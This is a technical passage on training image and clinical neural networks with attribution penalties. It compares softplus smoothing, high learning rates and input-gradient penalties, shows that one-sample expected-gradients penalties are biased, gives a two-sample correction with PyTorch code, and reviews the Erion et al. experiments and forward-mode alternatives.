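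In this example, $\beta$ between 5 and 10 is a reasonable compromise, and it matches the range in which Dombrowski's CIFAR-10 networks kept their accuracy. But no value of $\beta$ suits every network, because its effect depends on the size of the units' inputs. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the output of a ReLU network, but in a softplus network it has the same effect as doubling that unit's $\beta$. Rescaling both units of the two-unit network this way raises the softplus attribution at $\beta=1$ from 0.17 to 0.37, while the ReLU attribution stays at 0.5. Training can therefore lower a softplus penalty by changing the scale of the weights, without changing the function the ReLU network computes.

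If $\beta$ is chosen so that softplus reproduces the exact derivative, it also reproduces that derivative's side effects. The earlier unit $\max(0,\,a\,x_1+2x_2-0.8)$, with $a=-1$ and feature 1 forbidden, could lower its penalty by switching off. The derivative of the attribution with respect to $a$ is 0.2 when estimated by sampling the ReLU, but its exact value is $-0.6$. With softplus it is 0.30 at $\beta=1$ and $-0.46$ at $\beta=10$, and it changes sign near $\beta=3$. At low $\beta$, gradient descent moves the weight on the forbidden feature towards zero, which is the purpose of the penalty. At $\beta=10$, it makes the weight more negative, which pushes the unit towards switching off.

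### Smoothing compared with a gradient penalty and a high learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared activation smoothing with several other ways to make attributions stable. Their proposal is to train with a high learning rate, without a penalty or a new activation. They argue that stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate $\eta$ can settle only where the loss is fairly flat in parameter space, meaning its curvature is below about $2/\eta$. Under some assumptions, the loss is then also flat with respect to the input, and attributions change less when the image changes.

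One of these assumptions is that training is close to convergence. Another is that a certain ratio between the size of the activations and their sensitivity to the input does not fall as the learning rate rises. The second assumption was checked on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The argument may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which many people use to train transformers.

The comparison includes a method that they call explicit curvature regularization. Its penalty is

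$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_y(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. Since $-\log p_y$ is the cross-entropy, this is Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the input gradient of the loss. It contains no second derivative with respect to the input, so it penalises the size of the gradient rather than the curvature.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a small gradient norm naturally comes with a small Hessian norm, and proposes dividing the Hessian norm by the gradient norm to separate curvature from gradient size. For example, if every score shrinks to a tenth of its value, so do the gradient and the Hessian, but the relative importance of the pixels stays the same.

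Training with this penalty took about four times as long as standard training on an Nvidia A100 GPU, although it requires only about twice as many operations.

To measure stability, Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for a small change to each image that turned the attribution as far as possible from its original direction while keeping the log-probabilities similar. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the direction never changes and can reach about 2 if it reverses. They trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the score over 500 images. They replaced ReLU with a smooth function either before training or afterwards, without retraining. For ResNet-50, the smooth function was softplus with $\beta=1$. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which normally uses GELU, they started with ReLU and replaced it with GELU.

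| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
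| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Adversarial training trains on images altered to raise the loss, and sharpness-aware minimisation does something similar with altered parameters.

Replacing the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with softplus at $\beta=1$ gave perfectly stable attributions but only 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Softplus is always larger than the ReLU, by up to 0.69 per unit at this $\beta$, and the excess probably accumulates through the many layers. If an attribution penalty used softplus at $\beta=1$ for the attribution only, the ReLU network would keep its accuracy, but the penalty would constrain a softplus network that cannot classify the images.

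Replacing ReLU with softplus before training kept most of the accuracy and reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-50 as much as the high learning rate did. The effect varied with $\beta$ in a way the researchers could not explain. At $\beta=7$ the attributions became less stable, and retraining with softplus did not consistently make them more stable than swapping the activation after training.

The ranking also changed with the data and the network. On CIFAR-10, smoothing before training reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.08, while the input-gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. For small vision transformers, smoothing made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (0.28 with smoothing, 0.29 without) or on STL-10, another small image dataset (0.69 with and without).

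The case for a high learning rate is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers trained the standard ResNet-50 at a learning rate of 0.005, which they set low enough for every method to train, and the high-learning-rate version at 0.5. The higher rate improved accuracy by six points, so the baseline was probably not well tuned. Someone who has already tuned the learning rate would gain less.

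The search for harmful changes may also have been less effective on the ReLU networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues attributed log-probabilities instead of raw scores, so the softmax supplies a second derivative even in a ReLU network and the search can run without softplus. But that second derivative leaves out the effect of units switching on or off, which a softplus network's second derivative includes, so the search could miss some changes that would alter a ReLU network's attributions. This would make the ReLU networks, including those trained with the gradient penalty or a high learning rate, look more stable than they are.

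Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested attributions based on attention weights, which measure how much each part of the image draws on the others. Methods that stabilised gradients often did not stabilise these attributions, and sometimes made them worse. Replacing the softmax in the attention layers with an unnormalised function helped when that function used GELU but not when it used softplus, and they did not determine why.

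A high learning rate or a smooth activation cannot substitute for a penalty with a mask, because neither specifies that the background should not matter.

### GELU and SiLU

Many current models already use smooth activations, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as the norm in modern architectures. Its test models include the transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3, which use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet, which use SiLU. The convolutional ResNet-101 is still piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

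GELU and SiLU multiply the unit's input by a smooth gate:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(h)=h\,\Phi(h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(h)=\frac{h}{1+e^{-h}},$$

where $\Phi(h)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $h$. GELU is a relative of the ReLU averaged over normal noise. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) sets out, that average is $h\,\Phi(h)+n(h)$, where $n$ is the normal density, and its slope is $\Phi(h)$. GELU leaves out $n(h)$, and this gives it an unusual slope that reaches $1.13$ at its highest and $-0.13$ at its lowest.

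When its slope is negative, a nearly closed unit can push the output in the opposite direction. In the two-unit network, GELU gives unit 2 a slope of $-0.08$, so that unit's share of the attribution becomes positive and $\varphi$ rises to 0.63. With SiLU, the slope at the same input is 0.07 and $\varphi$ is 0.47. A ReLU surrogate for either function would give $\varphi = 0.5$.

Networks that already use a smooth activation such as GELU or SiLU don't need a softplus copy. The penalty is computed on the deployed network, the biases receive a gradient, and the sampled derivative of integrated gradients is correct on average. These activations also bend fairly gently, which keeps the noise of a single sample low for units with inputs of moderate size. The second derivative at zero is 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, the same as for softplus with $\beta$ of about 3.2 and 2.

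But a smooth activation adds computation to double backpropagation, because it requires the gating calculation that a raw-score penalty in a ReLU network can skip. The penalty still acts only at the points where the program evaluates it, so a small gradient at a training image does not guarantee a small gradient nearby. Training can also still lower the penalty by moving a unit to a flatter part of its activation curve, as in the tanh example.

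## What does a penalty on a single random sample of the gradient constrain?

Expected gradients replace the many gradient evaluations of integrated gradients with a few random samples, often one per training example. A penalty on the square of a one-sample estimate constrains the size of the gradient at random points between training examples. This differs from constraining the attribution, because positive and negative gradients along a line cancel in the attribution but not in a sum of squares.

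### The estimator as an algorithm

For a batch of training examples, the program takes these steps:

1. It shifts the batch by one position, so that each example $x$ has its neighbour in the batch as its reference $x'$.
2. It draws a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each example and forms the point $z=x'+\alpha(x-x')$.
3. It runs the network on $z$ and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to $z$, recording the operations for the second backward pass.
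4. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the example and the reference.

The result for feature $i$ is one sample of its attribution:

$$G_i=(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(z;\theta)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For $k$ samples, the program shifts the batch $k$ times and averages the results. The shifted neighbour works as a random draw from the training data as long as the program shuffles the data first. The research group's PyTorch package, published on GitHub under the name suinleelab, instead draws its references from a separate background dataset, for which the group recommends the full training set.

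In PyTorch, one sample for a batch of examples in rows takes a few lines:

```python
def eg_sample(model, x, y, shift):
    ref = x.roll(shift, dims=0)
    alpha = torch.rand(len(x), 1)
    z = (ref + alpha * (x - ref)).requires_grad_(True)
    score = model(z)[torch.arange(len(x)), y].sum()
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(score, z, create_graph=True)
    return (x - ref) * g

G1 = eg_sample(model, x, y, shift=1)
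penalty = (mask * G1 ** 2).sum(dim=1).mean()
```

The last line is a squared penalty on the features that the mask marks as forbidden.

### The case for a single sample

In 2021, Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and two colleagues published an expanded version of their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They argued that $k=1$ is enough because training averages over thousands of batches, which smooths out the noise in any one attribution. They compared this to ordinary gradient descent, which also works with noisy gradients from small batches. They used $k=1$ for images, $k=10$ for gene expression and $k=100$ for a small health dataset.

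Explaining a trained model takes many more samples, such as the 100 to 200 that Erion and colleagues needed on synthetic data. *XU-RS* (2026) explains the outputs of two language models, using 512 samples for one and, for the other, 1,024 for each of three sets of references. Erion and colleagues argued that training with $k=1$ still draws tens of thousands of references in one pass through the data.

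But each of those references belongs to a different training example. The program computes the penalty from each one-sample attribution before averaging, so training averages the penalties rather than the attributions.

In gradient descent, the task loss over a dataset is an average of the losses on individual examples, so the gradient from a random batch is correct on average. This reasoning does not apply to an attribution penalty, which is a function of an average. Applying the function to each sample and then averaging can give a different result from applying it to the average, unless the function is linear, and squares and absolute values are not.

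Erion and colleagues also had experimental evidence for $k=1$. They trained a model on synthetic data and used the penalty to remove its dependence on one of two correlated features. Expected gradients with $k=1$ had a convergence time of 0.150, compared with 0.250 for plain gradients and 0.989 for integrated gradients. Larger values of $k$ needed more gradient evaluations in total. This supports $k=1$ for making a model ignore a feature, which is the task where the difference between the two quantities helps.

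### The variance becomes part of the objective

Let $\varphi$ be the exact attribution of one feature for one example, and let $V$ be the variance of a single sample $G$. The average of $k$ independent samples, $\hat\varphi_k$, has mean $\varphi$ and variance $V/k$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_k^{\,2}\big]=\varphi^2+\frac Vk .$$

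The estimate of the attribution is correct on average, but the estimate of the penalty is on average too large by $V/k$. More training steps do not reduce this excess, because it does not average out. The choice of $k$ therefore changes what training minimises. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 at the same penalty strength keeps the weight on the squared attribution the same but cuts the weight on the variance to a tenth.

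With $k=1$ the two parts add up to

$$\varphi^2+V=\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-x_i')^2\left(\frac{\partial f(z;\theta)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

This is an input-gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, except that the program evaluates the gradient at random points between training examples instead of at the examples themselves, and gives more weight to features that differ a lot from the reference.

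Where the gradient is evaluated matters in the earlier example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is flat at $x=2$. With reference 0, a random point between 0 and 2 falls where the slope is 1 with probability one half, and the sample is then $2\times1=2$. Otherwise it is 0. The expected square is 2, which is the squared attribution (1) plus the variance (1). A one-sample penalty on this feature therefore has a positive expected value, while a penalty on the gradient at $x=2$ is zero.

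### A tent-shaped function

The variance matters most when the attribution is zero and the gradient is not. Consider one feature and the function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),$$

with reference 0 and input 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first half of the line and falls back to 0 over the second half, so its graph looks like a tent. The slope is 1 and then $-1$. The integrated gradient is the average of the two, which is 0, and this agrees with completeness because the output is the same at both ends.

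A single sample is either 1 or $-1$, so the one-sample penalty is always 1. The exact penalty on this feature is 0. Someone who logs the penalty during training would see a steady value and have no reason to suspect the estimate.

The table gives the expected penalty for different numbers of samples. It includes a penalty on the absolute value of the attribution, which suinleelab's example code uses with $k=1$.

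| Samples | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $k=2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $k=10$ | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| $k=32$ | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| $k=100$ | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Exact attribution | 0 | 0 |

With $k$ samples, the excess in the squared penalty falls in proportion to $1/k$. The excess in the absolute-value penalty falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, so 8% of it remains even with 100 samples.

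To see what this does in training, let the network adjust the two output weights, $f(x)=u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, starting from $u=1$ and $w=2$. The slopes are $u$ and $u-w$, the attribution is $u-w/2$, and the variance of one sample is $w^2/4$. The expected penalty is

$$\Big(u-\frac w2\Big)^2+\frac{w^2}{4k}.$$

The exact penalty contains only the first term. It is zero for every tent with $w=2u$, however tall, so its gradient there is zero and training does not change the function. The penalty with $k$ samples has a derivative of $1/k$ with respect to $w$ at the starting point. Gradient descent lowers $w$, which tilts the tent, and then lowers both weights together. The only minimum of this penalty is $u=w=0$, where the function is flat.

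The kinks in this example stay at 0 and 0.5 for any output weights, so the moving-kink error of ReLU networks does not contribute to the effect, which comes entirely from squaring a noisy estimate.

### Removing the bias with two samples

Two independent samples of the same attribution, $G^{(1)}$ and $G^{(2)}$, remove the excess. The expected product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

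$$\mathbb{E}\big[G^{(1)}G^{(2)}\big]=\varphi\cdot\varphi=\varphi^2 .$$

In the tent example, the two samples have the same sign half the time and opposite signs the other half, so their product is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. Its average is 0, which is the exact penalty. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, called the double-sampling problem, because the squared error of a predicted value also contains the square of an average.

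The code needs one more sample and a different last line:

```python
G2 = eg_sample(model, x, y, shift=2)
penalty = (mask * G1 * G2).sum(dim=1).mean()
```

The two calls draw separate positions and use different neighbours as references. With more than two samples, the program can average the product over all pairs, which equals

$$\frac{\big(\sum_s G^{(s)}\big)^2-\sum_s \big(G^{(s)}\big)^2}{k(k-1)} .$$

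The correction adds noise and computation. In the tent example, the one-sample penalty is always 1, whereas the two-sample product jumps between 1 and $-1$. Because the product can be negative, a single step can push the slopes further apart, and only the average over many steps is right. By the operation count used earlier, a training step for a 16-layer network takes 94 operations with one sample and 157 with two, or three and five times as many as an ordinary step.

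Another version reduces computation by holding the first sample constant and using $2\,G^{(1)}G^{(2)}$ as the penalty. Its gradient has the same average, because $2\varphi\,\nabla\varphi$ is the derivative of $\varphi^2$. The first sample needs no second backward pass, and the step takes 126 operations. In a ReLU network, neither version gives the exact derivative of $\varphi^2$, because the sampled $\nabla\varphi$ omits the movement of the kinks.

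Two samples also allow the designer to set the weight of the variance directly. Half the squared difference between the samples has an expected value of $V$, so the penalty

$$G^{(1)}G^{(2)}+\frac c2\big(G^{(1)}-G^{(2)}\big)^2$$

has an expected value of $\varphi^2+cV$. Setting $c=1$ gives the same average as a one-sample penalty, $c=0.1$ matches ten samples, and $c=0$ gives the exact squared attribution. The designer can then choose how much to penalise the variance without tying the choice to the computing budget.

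No such correction exists for absolute values. Suppose each sample is 1 with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise, so the attribution $\varphi$ is $2p-1$. The expected value of any function of $k$ samples is a polynomial in $p$, but $|2p-1|$ has a corner at $p = 1/2$, so it is not a polynomial. Therefore, no estimate of $|\varphi|$ from a finite number of samples is correct on average for every $p$. The bias disappears if all the samples for a feature have the same sign, because the absolute value of their average then equals the average of their absolute values. Squared penalties keep their excess even in that case.

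### When the extra term helps

The variance term helps when the penalty is meant to make the network ignore a feature. An attribution of zero is weak evidence that the network ignores the feature. The tent has zero attribution, yet its output depends on $x$ everywhere between 0 and 1. The one-sample squared penalty is zero only if the gradient is zero at almost every point on the lines between training examples that differ in the feature, and a network that meets this condition does not use the feature in that region.

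The one-sample penalty is therefore stricter than the exact one and closer to what the designer of a mask wants. It also prevents training from satisfying the penalty by making positive and negative gradients cancel while the dependence remains.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) starts from a similar concern. It argues that a penalty on the gradient at the training example alone is a poor signal when that gradient changes quickly nearby. Its objective penalises the largest gradient on the masked features that any small change to those features can produce:

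$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_xf(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $m$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The exact maximum is intractable for complex networks, so training relies on approximations. A one-sample expected-gradients penalty covers longer distances, all the way to other training examples, but it controls the average squared gradient, so a short steep stretch of the line can survive.

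An ablation by Erion and colleagues may be further evidence that random sampling is useful in itself. In their image experiments, expected gradients with a single fixed reference gave much more robust networks than standard integrated gradients, which differ only in using fixed positions on the line. They attributed most of their method's advantage to the random positions. The variance term would explain this, since it is absent when the positions are fixed, but they did not test that explanation.

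Using fixed points also introduces error. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) trains with integrated gradients at $T$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input. On the tent, three such points have slopes 1, $-1$ and $-1$, so the estimated attribution is $-1/3$ and its square is $1/9$, compared with an expected square of $1/3$ for three random points. With $T=1$, the method becomes the gradient at the input times the input's difference from the reference.

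### When it distorts

Many attribution penalties ask for something other than zero. The variance term then pulls the network towards a model that nobody asked for.

When the target attribution is not zero, a one-sample penalty can make the learned attribution too small. Suppose a linear model $f=wx$ should have an attribution of 1 for a feature whose value is 1, and the references have the value 0 or 1 equally often. The exact attribution is $w/2$, so the correct weight is 2. A one-sample penalty compares the target with $w$ half the time and with 0 the other half, so the best weight is 1 and the attribution settles at 0.5. With $k$ samples it settles at $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.91 for ten samples and 0.99 for a hundred. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* trains a text classifier to match given non-zero word scores, so replacing its integrated gradients with a few random samples would introduce the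 same bias.

**Smoothness.** The image penalty of Erion and colleagues, called total variation, adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{i,j}|\varphi_{i+1,j}-\varphi_{i,j}|+|\varphi_{i,j+1}-\varphi_{i,j}| .$$

Take two neighbouring pixels with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in a linear model. Both have the value 1 in the image, and in the references each is 0 or 1 at random, independently of the other. The exact attributions are $w_1/2$ and $w_2/2$, so the exact penalty is $|w_1-w_2|/2$. Working through the four possible references gives the expected one-sample penalty:

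$$\frac{|w_1-w_2|}{4}+\frac{|w_1|+|w_2|}{4}.$$

The one-sample penalty keeps half of the intended penalty and replaces the rest with a penalty on the size of the weights. If both weights are 1, the model is already perfectly smooth and the exact penalty is 0, but the one-sample penalty is 0.5. The effect should be smaller in photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a reference usually have similar values.

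Some penalties, such as those for sparsity, depend on a feature's importance over the whole dataset, which Erion and colleagues define as its average absolute attribution over $n$ examples, $\bar\varphi_i=\frac1n\sum_\ell|\varphi_i^\ell|$. Averaging over examples does not remove the bias caused by sampling noise, because the absolute value is taken before the average.

Suppose that for every patient, each sample of one feature's attribution is exactly 1. Another feature has an exact attribution of 0 because the model's output rises and then falls in a tent shape, so each sample is 1 or −1. The exact absolute attributions, averaged over patients, are 1 and 0. With one sample per patient, both averages are 1 however many patients there are, so a sparsity penalty would treat the two features as equally important. The second average falls to 0.25 with 10 samples per patient and 0.08 with 100.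 If the penalty instead averaged the signed attributions over patients and squared the result, the excess would shrink with the number of patients as well as with the number of samples per patient, $k$.

### Why the attributions must be normalised

A model can reduce the smoothness penalty without making its attributions smoother, whether or not the gradient is sampled. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 0.1 leaves every predicted class unchanged but shrinks the input gradient and every attribution to a tenth. The total variation falls by 90%, although the attribution map is just as rough relative to its scale. The task loss partly discourages this, because smaller scores make the predictions less confident, but a strong penalty can outweigh it.

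Erion and colleagues divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the total variation, so that the network could not lower the penalty just by shrinking the attributions. For example, a row of pixels with attributions 1, 3, 1 and 3 has a total variation of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Scaling the attributions by 0.1 reduces these to 0.6 and 0.1, but the ratio is still 6. The network can lower the penalty only by changing the pattern of the attributions.

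Normalising does not remove the sampling bias, because the program computes the standard deviation from the same one-sample map. The penalty measures the map's roughness relative to its spread, and much of both the roughness and the spread can be noise.

Their sparsity penalty has a similar safeguard built in. It uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every feature has the same importance and close to 1 when one feature has nearly all of it:

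$$G(\bar\varphi)\propto\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|\bar\varphi_i-\bar\varphi_j|}{\sum_i\bar\varphi_i}.$$

A factor common to the numerator and denominator cancels. Their gene expression penalty has no such division, but the network in that experiment predicts a measured quantity, so shrinking its outputs would directly raise the task loss.

### Smoothness on images

Erion and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with $k=1$ and the smoothness penalty, and added random noise to the test images. For comparison, they applied the same penalty to plain input gradients. They trained five networks for each method.

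On clean images, accuracy fell from 0.93 without the penalty to 0.85 with it. At high noise levels, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Penalising plain gradients instead did not produce this robustness.

The comparison depends on how they chose the penalty strength $\lambda$. They tried 20 values, each ten times the one before, and kept the one with the lowest penalty among those that left test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. This gave $\lambda = 0.001$ for both attributions. Steps of ten are coarse, and the same $\lambda$ need not constrain the network equally in both cases, because a gradient and an expected-gradients attribution have different scales. They also used test accuracy to choose $\lambda$, so the results on clean images are not a fully independent check.

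When Erion and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1%, it was 0.925 with the penalty and 0.930 without, and both penalties improved robustness slightly. The large advantage of expected gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore comes with an eight-point loss in accuracy on clean images.

The evidence on handwritten digits is mixed. In the preprint, accuracy on clean digits was 0.984 with the expected-gradients penalty, 0.989 with the gradient penalty and 0.993 with neither. Erion and colleagues wrote there that the two penalties did similarly. The journal version reports that expected gradients gave far more robustness to noise than the gradient penalty.

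They also fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after a further quarter of an epoch with a doubled penalty. The attribution maps looked clearer, including those made with integrated gradients and plain gradients, which training had not used. This would be expected if the penalty acts on individual gradients between images, but a change in the exact attributions could also cause it.

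### Drug response

The leukaemia experiment predicts drug response from gene expression, using 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs. In the last few epochs, Erion and colleagues penalised the squared difference in importance between genes that are known to interact.

The penalised networks predicted drug response better than ordinary ones ($p=0.002$ over ten retrainings with new splits of the data). Several controls narrow down the cause:

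- With a randomised interaction network, the penalty made no significant difference ($p=0.23$).
- A penalty that shrank all attributions equally gave no significant gain ($p=0.12$).
- Extra epochs without the penalty made no difference ($p=0.76$).
- The same interaction penalty on plain gradients was not significantly better than no penalty.

The first two controls show that the benefit came from the biological information and not from smaller attributions in general. The last control is the one that matters for the choice of attribution, but its penalty may have been badly weighted. They had set the penalty's weight to 100 so that the penalty matched the size of the task loss, and they describe the procedure for gradients as identical. Gradients lack the factor $x_i-x_i'$, so a weight that suits expected gradients may be wrong for them.

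### Mortality with 100 patients

The health experiment predicts whether a person will be alive ten years after a medical survey, from 118 features such as age, sex and blood measurements. The survey covers 13,000 people, but the networks trained on only 100 of them, and another 100 were used to choose settings. Erion (2021), in *New AI Frameworks for Real-World Clinical Prediction*, explains the interest in such small samples with the example of the rare disorder alkaptonuria, for which the largest dataset ever gathered contained 125 patients.

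The penalty used the Gini coefficient to concentrate importance in a few features. Because there were only 100 training patients, Erion and colleagues used all of them as references, so $k=100$. They repeated the experiment on 200 random samples of patients and compared the penalty with alternatives by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

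The table shows $t$ statistics from paired tests. A positive value means the Gini penalty on expected gradients did better, and a larger value means it did so more consistently. The statistics do not measure the size of the difference.

| Compared with | $t$ for AUC | $t$ for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Sum of absolute expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini coefficient of plain gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
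| Sum of absolute plain gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

Replacing only expected gradients with plain gradients made the models less accurate and less sparse, and so did replacing only the Gini coefficient. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, which needs no double backpropagation, came closest to the full method in accuracy.

Of the three experiments, this one most strongly supports expected gradients, but it provides little evidence about $k=1$. With 100 samples, the variance adds a hundredth as much to a squared penalty as it does with one sample, and roughly a tenth as much to an absolute-value penalty.

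### A replication with different values of k

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* repeated the mortality experiment with the same penalty and varied the number of references, $k$. The AUC rose with $k$. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match a method that computes exact integrated gradients in one backward pass for a restricted type of network. With more references, they did slightly better than that method.

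The researchers tuned the penalty strength only at $k=1$, choosing from five values between 0.01 and 100, and used the same strength for larger $k$. Part of the change could therefore come from a shift in the penalty's effective strength. But this choice favoured $k=1$, so tuning each $k$ separately would probably not make one sample look better.

The result is consistent with the synthetic experiment, where $k=1$ was the most efficient choice. That experiment measured the computation needed to remove one feature, while the replication measured the quality of a model trained to concentrate importance in a few features. Sparsity depends on comparing the sizes of attributions, and noise makes weak features look more important than they are.

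The same researchers measured how well a single sample ranks pixels by importance. They masked the pixels of ImageNet images from the least to the most important, according to each method, and recorded how high an AlexNet's score for the correct class stayed. Integrated gradients with 128 points scored 7.57, one sample of expected gradients 4.92, random rankings 3.68 and plain gradients 3.62. One sample is better than a plain gradient on this measure, but its improvement over a random ranking is only about a third of that of integrated gradients.

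They also point out that a single sample lacks most of the formal guarantees of expected gradients, including completeness. In the tent example, completeness requires an attribution of 0, but every individual sample is 1 or $-1$. The guarantees hold for the average over many samples, which a program with $k=1$ never computes for any one example.

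## Can the second backward pass be avoided?

Training against attributions doesn't require differentiating a backward pass. Forward-mode differentiation gives the exact attribution along one direction, and perturbation penalties compare the network's outputs for two inputs. Both need about as much arithmetic as double backpropagation. Other methods keep the second backward pass but run it only once, or only through the last few layers.

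### Forward-mode differentiation

The second backward pass of double backpropagation begins by propagating the direction $v$ up through the weights and gates to the attribution $\varphi=\langle\nabla_x s,v\rangle$. Forward-mode differentiation instead propagates $v$ alongside the activations during the original forward pass.

In the two-unit network with $x=(1,2)$ and $v=(0,1)$, multiplying $v$ by the hidden weights gives $(0.5,-1)$. The gates are 1 and 0, which leaves $(0.5,0)$, and applying the output weights gives $\varphi=0.5$. One backward pass through this calculation gives the same derivative of the penalty with respect to the first unit's weights as before, $(0,0.5)$.

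Fel and colleagues include forward mode as an alternative in their PyTorch code. For a concept direction `v` inside the network, a training step needs only these lines:

```python
acts = encoder(x)
directions = v.repeat(len(acts), 1)  # one copy of v per example
scores, attribution = torch.func.jvp(readout, (acts,), (directions,))
penalty = attribution.square().mean()
(task_loss(scores, labels) + lam * penalty).backward()
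```

Their version runs the readout once for the score and again for the derivative. The function `torch.func.jvp` returns both, so one run is enough.

The saving in arithmetic is negligible. In a network with $L$ layers, carrying the activations and the direction upward takes $2L$ linear operations, and the backward pass through both takes $2(L-1)$. For 16 layers the total is 62, compared with 63 for double backpropagation. Memory use is also similar, because the program stores the carried direction at every layer instead of the backward signals.

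With this approach, the library never has to differentiate a backward rule, but it needs a forward-mode rule for each operation, which a fused attention kernel may also lack. The penalty and its derivative are the same as with double backpropagation, so a ReLU network still loses the gating term and its biases still receive no gradient from a raw-score penalty.

Forward mode suits a penalty on a few forbidden directions, because each direction needs its own carried vector, which adds 31 operations in the 16-layer network. Ten directions take 341 operations, and a separate direction for each of 784 pixels would take more than 24,000. Double backpropagation takes 63 operations however many pixels there are.

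There are two ways to apply forward mode to a mask with many pixels. The first computes the whole input gradient $g$ with an ordinary backward pass, without recording it, and works out the weights $c_i=\partial\Omega/\partial g_i$. The program then holds these weights constant and uses them as the direction, because

$$\nabla_\theta\Omega=\nabla_\theta\,\langle g,c\rangle .$$

This is exact for any differentiable penalty on the input gradient. It takes 94 operations, half as many again as double backpropagation.

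The second way uses a random direction. For a squared penalty, the program gives each masked pixel a random sign $\epsilon_i$ of 1 or $-1$ and uses the signs as the direction. The products of different pixels average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i M_i\,\epsilon_i\,g_i\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_i M_i\,g_i^2 .$$

If both features of the two-unit network are forbidden, the input gradient is $(1,0.5)$ and the penalty is $1.25$. This penalty can be estimated by giving each gradient entry a random sign, adding the entries and squaring the sum. Equal signs give $1.5^2=2.25$ and opposite signs give $0.5^2=0.25$, which average to $1.25$. The estimate is therefore correct on average, whereas the one-sample attributions of expected gradients add a variance term to the penalty. Using random signs takes 62 operations, but each estimate is noisy, and the method does not work for penalties on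 absolute values.

### Comparing two outputs

A perturbation penalty changes the forbidden feature and penalises the change in the output. Fel and colleagues define three versions for a direction $v$ in the activations $z$:

- **Noise** adds a random amount $\xi$ of the direction, and the penalty is the square of $s(z+\xi v)-s(z)$.
- **Deletion** removes the coordinate $\langle z,v\rangle$ from the activations.
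- **Shuffle** replaces that coordinate with the one from another example.

Each version needs two forward passes and one ordinary backward pass through both, the same arithmetic as training on a batch twice as large. For 16 layers, that is 62 operations. Fused attention, compilation and checkpointing all work, because the program differentiates only once.

A perturbation that crosses a kink gives the bias a gradient, which the exact local derivative cannot do. Take the unit $f(x)=\max(0,wx-b)$ with $w=1$ and $b=0.5$, so the kink is at $x=0.5$. A step of size $h=0.2$ from $x=0.4$ ends at $0.6$, and the change in the output per unit of input is

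$$q=\frac{f(0.6)-f(0.4)}{0.2}=\frac{(0.6\,w-b)-0}{0.2}=0.5 .$$

| Quantity | Value | Derivative for $w$ | Derivative for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gradient at 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finite difference from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | −5 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 to 1, sampled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deletion, $f(1)-f(0)$ | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

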